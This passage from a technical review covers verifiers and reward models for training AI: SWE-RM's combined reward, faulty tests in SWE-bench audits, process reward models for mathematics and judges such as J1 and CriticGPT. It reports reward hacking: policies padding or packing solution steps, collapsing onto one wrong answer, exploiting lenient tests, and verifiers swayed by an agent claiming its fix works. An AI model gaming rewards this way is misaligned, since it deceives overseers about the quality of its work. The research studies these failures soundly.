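For the main training experiment, the team combined the trained verifier's score with the test results. An attempt that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 plus the verifier's score. An attempt that fails gets the score alone, and an unfinished one gets the score minus 0.5. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a finished attempt that fails cannot get a higher reward than one that passes. Within each category, the verifier's score determines the ranking.

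This helps most when all 16 attempts at a task get the same test result, which provides no training signal. The verifier's scores still separate better attempts from worse ones.

After training with the combined reward, the agent resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% after training with tests alone. Training with the verifier alone progressed faster at the start but levelled off lower than training with the combined reward. The three-point difference is only 15 tasks, but the combined reward also beat tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. The verifier alone and tests alone gave nearly equal results on those four.

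The team also trained an agent with a poorly calibrated verifier. On the same four benchmarks, that agent scored only about half to two-thirds as high as the one trained with SWE-RM alone. The poorly calibrated verifier had learned from just 5,000 trajectories, all from other policies and with a 1:2 ratio, so it had disadvantages besides calibration.

### Learning from the tests it should improve on

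The SWE-RM team cites unreliable tests as one reason to train a verifier, but the verifier's labels come from the same kind of tests. They write that they "believe" the model can learn a cleaner signal than the individual labels contain if the dataset is large, diverse and filtered. The 3-point gain does not show that this happened, because a verifier that had learned every mistake in the tests could still produce the gain by distinguishing more finely between attempts.

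An example with numbers shows when a verifier can do better than its labels. Suppose that 30% of attempts are correct, and that the tests pass 95% of the correct attempts and 15% of the incorrect ones. The last two figures are invented for illustration, but 30% is realistic. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, sampled 14,628 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-Gym tasks, and about 30% passed. For 1,000 attempts, the numbers would be:

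| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Incorrect | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

Of the 390 positive labels, 285 (73%) are right, compared with 97.5% of the negative labels. The positives are less accurate because incorrect attempts are more common than correct ones, so even if only a small share of them pass the tests, they add many false successes. Keeping all 390 positives and a random 195 negatives, for a 2:1 ratio, raises the overall share of wrong labels from 12% to about 19%.

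If the labelling mistakes are random, a verifier can still learn the right distinction. Training on yes/no labels pushes the score for any recognisable type of attempt toward the share of "yes" labels in that type. A verifier that recognises correct code would score correct attempts in the original 1,000 at about 0.95 and incorrect ones at about 0.15. These scores aren't the true probabilities, but they rank every correct attempt above every incorrect one, so the verifier is more accurate than its labels.

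The result is different if all 105 false successes handle only the example in the issue, and the tests check only that example. Such patches always pass, so the verifier will learn to score them close to 1, and more data of the same kind will only push those scores closer to 1.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, applies the same distinction to training directly on imperfect checks. Random errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In the example this is 1 − 0.15 − 0.05, or 0.80, so the main effect would be slower learning. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, the reward wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct reward.

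Coding tests probably produce both kinds of errors. A test may require a particular function name that the issue never mentions. The verifier doesn't have access to the test, and hidden requirements differ between projects, so across many projects these errors should look much like random noise. Tests that check too little are more of a problem, because incomplete fixes may resemble one another from project to project. The SWE-RM team's filter removes tasks on which every attempt failed. This eliminates some tests that are too strict, along with some tasks that are merely hard, but it keeps tests that are too lenient because many attempts pass them.

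The combined reward also limits how far a good verifier can correct a bad test. If the tests fail a correct attempt that the verifier scores 0.9, and pass an incorrect one that it scores 0.1, the rewards are 0.9 and 1.1. The incorrect attempt still gets more, although the gap is 0.2 instead of the 1 it would be with the tests alone.

The evaluation also can't show whether SWE-RM is more accurate than the tests, because AUC, calibration error and the final resolve rates are all computed using test results as the truth. If SWE-RM correctly rejects a patch that the tests wrongly accept, this counts as an error. To find out which is more accurate, people would have to examine the attempts on which SWE-RM and the tests disagree.

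### Audits of the tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or description.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One problem involves adding support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not cover. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The benchmark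 describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The problems it found faulty make up about 16% of the full 500. The sample also over-represents problems with overly strict tests, because those tests make models fail. Problems whose tests accept bad patches look solved, so they are left out.

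OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, including the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

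This audit did look for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose that as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so automated review apparently tends to miss it. The best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed some of the broken ones.

Both audits examined evaluation sets, so neither gives an error rate for the labels that SWE-RM learned from. Training sets may well contain more faulty tests, since most training data gets less checking than SWE-bench Verified did. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select its final 500.

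There is some direct evidence for one training set, *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which has over 8,100 tasks created from the change histories of Python projects. A model wrote the issue descriptions, as well as tests for changes that had none. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker tried to write patches that were known to be wrong but would still pass the tests. It succeeded on at least 25.0% of the R2E-Gym tasks and on 28.5% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified. An ordinary agent would presumably get wrong patches through less often, but reinforcement learning might still find the same loopholes. How much they matter in training is unknown, since Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors for agents.

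### What a verifier picks up besides correctness

Jain and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among 26 attempts by the same agent. In one, a second agent wrote new tests for each issue. In the other, a learned verifier read each trajectory and its patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent resolved 43.7% of issues when the new tests were used to choose and 42.8% when the verifier was used, compared with 34.4% from a single attempt.

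The two methods failed in different ways. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests separated the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, so many patches tied. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

The learned verifier relied on more than the code. When Jain and colleagues trained it on patches alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They conclude that it depends heavily on the agent's written thoughts. In one incorrect trajectory that the verifier accepted, its attention was concentrated on passages where the agent wrote that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. But in their own ablation, removing only the thoughts lowered the result to 41.4%, which suggests that such comments play a smaller role. Most of the loss must therefore come from removing the rest of the trajectory,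 which includes the commands the agent ran and their output. These can be good evidence of whether a patch works.

A cue like "the fix works" may be harmless when a verifier ranks attempts from a fixed agent, but in reinforcement learning the policy could learn to write it more often. If the reward also included the tests, they would still catch some of the failures.

Jain and colleagues got their best result, 51.0%, by combining the learned verifier with tests. They kept the patches that the verifier scored highest, ranked them by the number of new tests they passed, and used the verifier's score to break ties. They also used the project's older tests to remove patches that broke existing features. As in SWE-RM's reward, the learned score mostly distinguishes between attempts with the same test results.

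Xu and colleagues' verifier reads an issue and four patches together, without the trajectories, and reasons about which patches are correct. They trained it on test labels from SWE-Gym, after removing some of the failures to balance the classes. On patches from other agents, about half of which had passed the tests, its judgments matched the test results 72.2% of the time.

The verifier then provided the only reward for training an agent on R2E-Gym issues, without running any tests. The agent's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 points to 26.2%. The verifier took less than a second per patch, about 50 times faster than testing. However, verifiers trained on benchmark results have not always worked well in real use.

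## Step labels in mathematics: four sources for one task

A test result gives a whole trajectory one label, regardless of how much of the work was correct. In mathematics, researchers have also labelled the individual steps of written solutions, so that a verifier, called a *process reward model*, can learn to find where the reasoning goes wrong. The step labels have come from people, from repeated attempts to finish a partial solution, from a language model acting as a judge, and from many model checks combined by vote. Because the task is much the same across all four sources, their labels are easier than usual to compare.

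### People mark each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems come from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral (correct but not moving the solution forward) or negative. The team showed labellers the right final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them toward one route.

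Before the main phase, each labeller marked 30 test questions and had to match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time. Each later round included another 10 to 20 test questions, and the team removed labellers whose performance dropped too far.

In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Labels for later steps are hard to define, since a solution that wrongly finds x = 2 can continue with valid algebra and make no progress toward the answer. Stopping early also means that labelling takes about as much work as judging whether the whole solution is correct, since without an answer key a person has to look for the first mistake anyway.

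In each of ten rounds, Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current best process reward model, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that reached a wrong answer, since each of these contained at least one step the model had misjudged. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase ended in a correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were still correct. The team estimates that this selection makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random. They measured this on small models, with labels from their large process reward model instead of people, because the experiment would have cost too much otherwise.

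The verifier scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores 0.60. When it selected from many sampled solutions, its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on outcome labels.

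Those two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled either step by step or as a whole. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think this is because a verifier trained on outcomes has to infer where a failed solution went wrong. On hard problems nearly every solution contains an error, so labelling another one incorrect adds little information.

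### Continuations in place of people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a definition. A step is good if it can lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a model called the completer reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then writes the rest several times. A program compares each final answer with the answer key. If *c* of *N* continuations succeed, the two possible labels are

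$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

If 3 of 8 continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is "correct". The method needs no human marks, but it depends on the same answer keys as outcome labels. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

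Whether a step can lead to the right answer is not the same as whether the step is correct, so these labels can be wrong. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils there are in three boxes of 12 plus five loose ones, and a solution starts with "3 × 12 = 38", which is wrong. In six of eight continuations, the completer adds five and answers 43. In the other two, it recalculates, gets 36 and answers 41, which matches the key. The step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of "correct" despite its arithmetic error.

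Hard problems can cause the opposite error, where a correct step is labeled wrong. Suppose a solution to an olympiad problem opens with a correct and useful reduction, but the completer cannot finish the proof from there. All eight continuations fail, so the step gets 0 under both rules. Even if the completer has a 5% chance of success each time, all eight will fail about 66% of the time.

Under the hard rule, sampling more continuations makes the labels more accurate for correct steps but less accurate for wrong ones. If the completer repairs an error 10% of the time, the chance of at least one repair is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own manual marks on 160 GSM8K steps. The labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels came closer to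 the human marks as the number of continuations grew, but verifiers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

Training on these labels produced a more useful verifier than training on outcomes did. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated 256 solutions to each problem in a subset of MATH, the Math-Shepherd verifier picked a correct one for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome-trained verifier. Used as a reward for reinforcement learning, the Math-Shepherd verifier raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while the outcome-trained verifier raised it to 31.3%.

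The verifier trained on Wang and colleagues' dataset did better than one trained on PRM800K at choosing among solutions. They suggest two reasons unrelated to label accuracy: their dataset was four times larger, and its solutions resembled those of the models they tested, whereas PRM800K contains only solutions from a GPT-4 model. They did not directly measure whether either verifier could find a mistake.

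### ProcessBench

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, supplied such a measure. Their benchmark has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A verifier must name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Its score on each set, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

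where *a* is the accuracy on solutions with an error and *b* the accuracy on solutions without one. A verifier that never finds fault has *b* = 100% but *a* = 0, so it scores zero.

The reference labels come from people with doctoral-level training in mathematics. Even they hesitated on olympiad problems, so the team gave them worked solutions to consult. Three annotators had to agree on a verdict for each solution they labeled. If the first three disagreed, the team added up to two more, and it discarded the solution if no three agreed. About 30% of solutions were discarded this way. Among the remaining Omni-MATH solutions that contained an error, the first three annotators had agreed on fewer than half. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the steps that are hardest to judge, and its scores probably overstate verifiers' accuracy slightly.

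The experts also found errors in solutions with a correct final answer. The share with an error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Outcome labeling marks all of these solutions correct. Continuation labeling will usually miss the errors too, because each solution already reached the right answer from a wrong step, and the completer may well find a similar path.

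### A model as judge

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group, compares continuation labels and human labels with labels from a language model judge. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, receives a problem and a solution but not the correct answer. It writes an analysis of each paragraph of the solution and stops at the first error.

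| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best of 8, average | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only they use the same solutions, and there the judge's labels are 6.4 points better at finding errors. The human labels did best with the least data. Part of their lead could come from how PRM800K selected solutions or from the GPT-4 model that wrote them, but these advantages would have to be large to explain a ten-point lead over the judge.

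The ranking of the label sources changes with difficulty, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, the Qwen continuation labels gave the best F1, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the human labels and 60.9 for the judge's. On Omni-MATH, they gave only 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the human labels and 36.1 for the judge's. The verifier trained on the continuation labels reported errors in almost half of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels did so for fewer than 5%. This is roughly what we would expect if correct steps on hard problems had often been labeled "wrong" in training. The verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data had the opposite problem, accepting 95% of the error-free solutions but locating only 4% of the errors.

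The judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when the team used it directly, but the small verifier trained on its labels scored only 46.5. Better labels alone might not close that gap.

### Why the ranking reverses

The order was different in best-of-8 selection, where the Qwen continuation labels ranked first and the human labels third. All four verifiers did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2. Zhang and colleagues argue that the measure is at fault. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a verifier can lose points for correctly rejecting a flawed derivation that reaches the right answer.

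The effect of the label source is clearest on 259 Omni-MATH solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. A verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for one trained on PRM800K. Several other public process reward models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so they seem to have learned to assess mostly the answer rather than each step.

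Continuation labels also require a different way of scoring a whole solution. Suppose a verifier gives each of three steps a score of 0.5, meaning that half of all continuations from that step succeed. Multiplying the scores gives 0.125, although the estimated chance of a correct ending is still 0.5. The last step's score alone worked better than the product for verifiers trained on continuations, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

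The choice of step labels depends on what the verifier is for. A developer who only needs to pick the right answer from a pool of samples has little reason to pay for human step labels. If the aim is to locate mistakes, or to avoid rewarding bad reasoning that happens to work, continuation labels are a poor choice on hard problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that step annotations are still particularly important for ProcessBench, and that a model trained on pseudo-labels instead scored very low.

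### What consensus filtering removes

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources, keeping a solution only if the continuation labels and the judge's labels placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 examples. A verifier trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than the one trained on all the continuation labels.

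The filter catches both failures described above. If the completer repairs "3 × 12 = 38", the continuations mark the step correct but the judge should mark it wrong, so the filter discards the solution. It also discards the solution if the completer fails after a correct olympiad step, because the continuations mark the step wrong and the judge should mark it correct. The filter also removes some of the judge's mistakes. It cannot remove an error that the judge misses and the completer repairs, because both sources mark the step correct. This is a real possibility when both are Qwen models with similar training. The filter probably also discards more of the hard problems than of the easy ones, though Zhang and colleagues don't report the losses by difficulty.

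Soft and hard labels worked about equally well on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering cut the set to 1.5 million. The team also tried stricter hard labels, which required two or more of the eight continuations to succeed, and performance fell as the threshold rose. Apparently, the stricter rule did more harm by rejecting correct steps than good by catching wrong ones.

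The released 7-billion-parameter model, trained with this filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in best-of-8 selection, which was better than choosing the most common answer. *Athena (2025)*, a paper on problems that combine text and images, filters labels similarly but compares two completers, one weak and one strong. It keeps a step's label only if both completers produce the same one, so it discards steps that only the strong completer can finish or repair.

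### Votes without an answer key

The consensus filter still needs an answer key for its continuations. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried to do without one by running the judge many times. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked every solution 16 times, for a total of about a million checks. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the team then kept one written check that matched the majority on every step as a training example, which left about 63,000 examples.

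They trained two kinds of generative verifier on the data, one that writes only a verdict for each step and one that also writes its reasons. For comparison, they made other training sets in which the checker was given the correct answer, checked only once, or voted only on whether the whole solution was right.

| How the labels were made | F1, verdicts only | F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One check, no answer | 63.9 | 59.8 |
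| Correct answer shown to the checker | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step worked slightly better than giving the checker the answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer distracts the checker, which tends to pass flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and reject sound steps when it does not. However, their account of the version with the answer doesn't mention voting, so the comparison seems to be between 16 checks without the answer and one check with it. Sixteen checks with the answer might do better than either, or the answer might distract all of them in the same way.

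The authors also marked 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their marks on 89% of the steps, and a single check on 76%. If each of the 16 checks had an independent 24% chance of being wrong on any step, a majority vote would be right nearly 99% of the time. The vote's measured agreement is ten points lower, so unless the human marks are wrong, many of the checker's errors must recur from one check to the next, and more votes would not remove them.

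A checker stronger than the model in training helps but is not essential. With a 14-billion-parameter checker, the same size as the verifier, voting still raised the score from 61.8 for a single check to 65.1. All the ScalePRM scores are below the 73.5 of Qwen's smaller model, whose training used answer keys and the consensus filter, but the two projects differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the missing answer key.

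### From step labels to a reward

Rahman and colleagues then used their verifiers as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. With the verifier that writes reasons, the policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% with a reward for matching final answers. With the verdict-only verifier it averaged 44.1%, even though that verifier was the better of the two on ProcessBench. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each, and on both the policy with the top average beat answer matching by one question, so its average lead of 3.5 points is less reliable than it looks.

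That reward used only the verifier's final yes or no. When the team put the step verdicts into the reward directly, the policy learned to exploit them. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps marked correct. A failed solution with three good steps and one bad one earns 0.30 from this part. Splitting each good step into three makes nine of the ten steps correct, which raises the reward to 0.36 without improving the mathematics. The policy learned to pad its solutions this way. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, it learned to pack the whole solution into one step.

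The team also tried skipping the verifier and rewarding the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers. This worked about as well as using the answer key at first, but collapsed after 150 training steps as the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The votes were useful for making labels in advance, when training could not change the solutions to fit the votes.

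All the ScalePRM experiments are in mathematics, where the team could check the results against known answers. The method should in principle extend to problems without answer keys, but a shared error among the 16 checks would be hardest to notice there.

### Steps that change an environment

The text of a written solution contains everything a model needs to continue it, so a completer can restart from the fourth step any number of times. An agent's step, however, may change something outside the text, such as by sending a message, deleting a file or placing an order. Agents also usually observe only part of the state they are acting on, as Yang and colleagues point out. Eight continuations from the middle of a task would need eight copies of the environment, including the parts the agent can't observe. Developers can often copy a sandbox for a coding agent, but they can rarely copy a live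 website.

It is also less clear what counts as a correct step. A search that finds nothing may still have been sensible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites this as a difference from mathematics, since an action's value has to be estimated from the task's eventual outcome. It proposes checking each step with a program, using the declared types of the step's inputs and outputs. This check needs no labels, but an action with the right types can still be a bad choice.

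Continuation labels work for some software tasks. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), a model reasons in steps toward a test that will reveal a bug. The labelling rule compares a step's success rate with that of the previous step, and uses a fixed threshold of one half for the first step or when the previous rate was zero. Comparing rates should help with hard problems. If a quarter of continuations succeed both before and after a step, the step has done no harm, and a relative rule can accept it where a threshold of one half would not. People reviewed 450 of the labels and corrected 46, about 10%. Because they could see the existing labels, they may have been more inclined to agree than Rahman and colleagues, who marked blind. The steps here are reasoning toward a single test case, so the completer can restart from the text. An agent that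 edits a repository as it goes would need its files restored before every continuation.

Human labelling avoids the replay problem by judging each step as it happens. In *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use several tools, an annotator marks each thought, action and input as correct if it is a reasonable move toward the answer. If a step is wrong, the annotator rewrites it, and the agent continues from the corrected version. The annotator can therefore label the whole task in one pass. However, someone has to follow the agent throughout, and after a correction, the later steps come from a history that the agent would not have produced alone.

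A judge can label a finished trajectory without rerunning it. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses the reasoning model QwQ-32B to judge the trajectories of a model that answers questions by searching for documents. On 50 trajectories, the researchers' own labels agreed with the judge's 84% of the time. A separate comparison with a frontier model measured agreement for each type of step using kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything new and useful.

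## Pairs with a known winner: J1 and planted errors

People, tests and model judges label work that already exists, and judging it is often the hardest part. Developers can sometimes avoid this by deciding in advance which of two answers should win, then producing a losing answer to pair with it, so nobody has to read the pair to label it.

### Three ways to make a losing answer

The simplest construction turns outcome labels into pairs. The developer takes a model's solutions to a problem with an answer key and picks one that reaches the right answer and one that doesn't. The losing solution contains a natural error, because the model was trying to solve the problem. The usual limits of outcome labels still apply.

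Most chat prompts have no answer key. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a paper from Meta, introduced a way to build pairs with a known winner without one. A model writes a slightly different version of the user's instruction and answers that version. The developer pairs this answer with an answer to the original instruction and records the answer to the original as the winner.

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for six that can be cooked a day ahead, and the altered version asks for one that takes 30 minutes. The answer to the altered version might be a well-written recipe for a stir-fry, which reheats badly. A judge can't reject it for clumsy writing, so it has to notice that the recipe doesn't fit the original request. But the label is right only if the two instructions need different answers. If the model suggests a quick lentil curry that keeps well overnight, the "losing" answer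 may serve the user just as well.

Another option is to insert an error into good work. The developer then knows which version is worse and where the error is, so the label can also train a critic to describe the problem. But someone has to think of the error, and people may not think of the mistakes that models make.

### A judge that trains on its own reasoning

*Self-Taught Evaluators* used constructed pairs to train Llama 3 70B as a judge, with no human preference labels in the training loop. For each pair, the model writes its reasoning and a verdict. The model then trains on the reasoning that led to the constructed winner, and the improved judge repeats the process.

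The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that this raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same judging setup reached 85.6% when trained on 10,000 human annotations in HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. Constructed labels were therefore at least competitive with a human-labelled set of that size. They are also easy to renew, since a developer can generate new pairs whenever better models make the old answers unrepresentative.

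*Reasoning Beyond Limits* warns that repeated rounds may amplify the initial model's biases. The constructed label gives some protection by keeping verdicts that pick the wrong answer out of the training data, but it can't filter out a biased verdict that matches the label. If the winning answers tend to be longer, for example, a judge that prefers long answers will often be right, and its reasoning will pass the filter.

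### J1's pairs and results

J1, the judge trained with reinforcement learning to give verdicts that match the labels, uses two of these constructions. Of its 22,000 training pairs, about 17,000 start from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and their losing answers respond to altered instructions. The other 5,000 start from MATH problems, and their losing answers are sampled solutions that don't match the answer key. Since every pair has a known winner, the same simple reward works for both types.

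Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on these pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The main results use the plain reward for a correct verdict.

| Benchmark | What the pairs test | Llama 70B before training | J1 70B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Human choices on Chatbot Arena | 65.9 | 66.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
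| PPE Correctness | Answers that a program can check | 65.7 | 72.9 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 85.4 | 93.3 | 7.9 | 16.2 |
| RM-Bench | Small differences in content, with varied style | 69.5 | 82.7 | 13.2 | 19.4 |
| JudgeBench | Hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 48.6 | 60.0 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | Whether an answer meets several constraints | 52.2 | 69.3 | 17.1 | 18.1 |

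The team selected its models by their accuracy on RewardBench, so the gains there may be slightly inflated. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a verdict counts only if the judge is right with the two responses shown in both orders, which explains the lower scores on those benchmarks.

At the larger size, much of the improvement seems to come from the pairs rather than from reinforcement learning. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, learned from the same 22,000 pairs but with direct preference optimization, which trains on examples of better and worse judgments. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 93.8 on RewardBench and 82.1 on RM-Bench, about the same as J1. At 8 billion parameters, J1 was clearly better, so the training method matters more for the smaller model.

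Whitehouse and colleagues also credit the quality of their pairs for J1's lead over DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge trained on over ten times as many preference pairs. On the two PPE sets together, J1 scored 69.6 and DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2. This is weak evidence for the quality of the pairs, because J1's base model, Llama 3.3 70B, already scored 65.8 before any judge training.

### Getting the same verdict in both orders

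Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right answer in both orders on 30.2% of the PPE Correctness pairs, not far above the 25% expected from independent guesses. Training on both orders with the plain reward raised this to 39.1%. The stricter both-orders reward raised it to 43.9% and reduced the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order was slightly lower with the stricter reward, at 58.4% instead of 59.2%.

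A different design avoids the problem by scoring each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 10. The judge gets a reward of 1 if the known winner receives the higher score. The label identifies only the better answer, so the judge has to work out its own scale from comparisons. This version put the right answer ahead on 53.8% of the pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%. Ties make it less reliable in other settings, but averaging many scores per answer helps. On human preferences, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 50.6 when it used one score per answer and 65.1 when it averaged 32.

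In other ablations, changing the prompt or adding a penalty for wrong verdicts made little consistent difference. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train separate judges on the mathematics pairs and the chat pairs, so their results don't show how much each construction contributed.

### Bugs planted by people

OpenAI's CriticGPT, the subject of *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), is an earlier example of training on inserted errors. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to critique code and measured how often it caught the inserted bugs. Because the bug is already known, checking a critique is much easier than reviewing the code from scratch.

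CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than a second group of human annotators did, and contractors preferred its critiques to those written by people. The human reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes per task, but some lacked the domain knowledge a task required, and they made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help. According to the paper, they represent the contractors used for ChatGPT, not the best reviewers available.

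ChatGPT with a suitable prompt also caught many more of the bugs than people did. It was not trained on this task, so its advantage over people can't come from having learned what planted bugs look like. CriticGPT's further improvement over ChatGPT might come partly from learning to recognize planted bugs, or it might reflect better code review. Results on planted bugs alone can't distinguish the two.

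### Mutated outputs from scientific software

Known errors can also test a hand-written grader. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 tasks from 500 existing programs, many of them scientific. An agent sees example inputs and outputs from a program, but not its code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way on hidden inputs. A grader compares the two programs' outputs. It must accept harmless differences, such as a 3D model that lists its facets in another order, and reject plausible but wrong outputs.

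To tune the grader, the team altered correct outputs in ways that determined the label in advance. One task has a correct value of 0.267706 and a relative tolerance of 0.0001, so an output can deviate by up to about 0.000027. The team labelled a change of 0.99 times the tolerance valid and a change of 1.01 times invalid. Another kind of alteration replaces one hidden input with a value from the public examples and reruns the original program. The output is internally consistent but belongs to a slightly different task, like an answer to an altered instruction.

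After tuning, the grader classified all 35,873 of these cases correctly, which is unsurprising because the team had used them to set the grader's tolerances. The team then froze the grader and tested it on 1,200 new cases made from 100 tasks. Its verdict differed from the label in nine cases. Six were valid 3D models that it wrongly rejected because they divided the same surface into different facets. Those six were a quarter of the 24 valid cases that involved geometry.

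To check the labels, two annotators judged 200 of the cases without seeing how they had been labeled. They agreed with each other on 96.0% of the cases. After their disagreements were settled, their judgments matched 98.0% of the labels, so four labels were wrong. In 16 cases from tasks that the team had marked in advance as high-risk, only 14 labels were correct.

An error rate of 2% is low compared with most other sources of labels, but it applies to tasks where an existing program defines the right output. The altered chat instructions in J1 have no such reference. The mutations served only to tune and test a set of rules, not to train a judge, so the audit measures the accuracy of constructed labels but not what a model would learn from them.

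### Spotting the plant instead of judging the work

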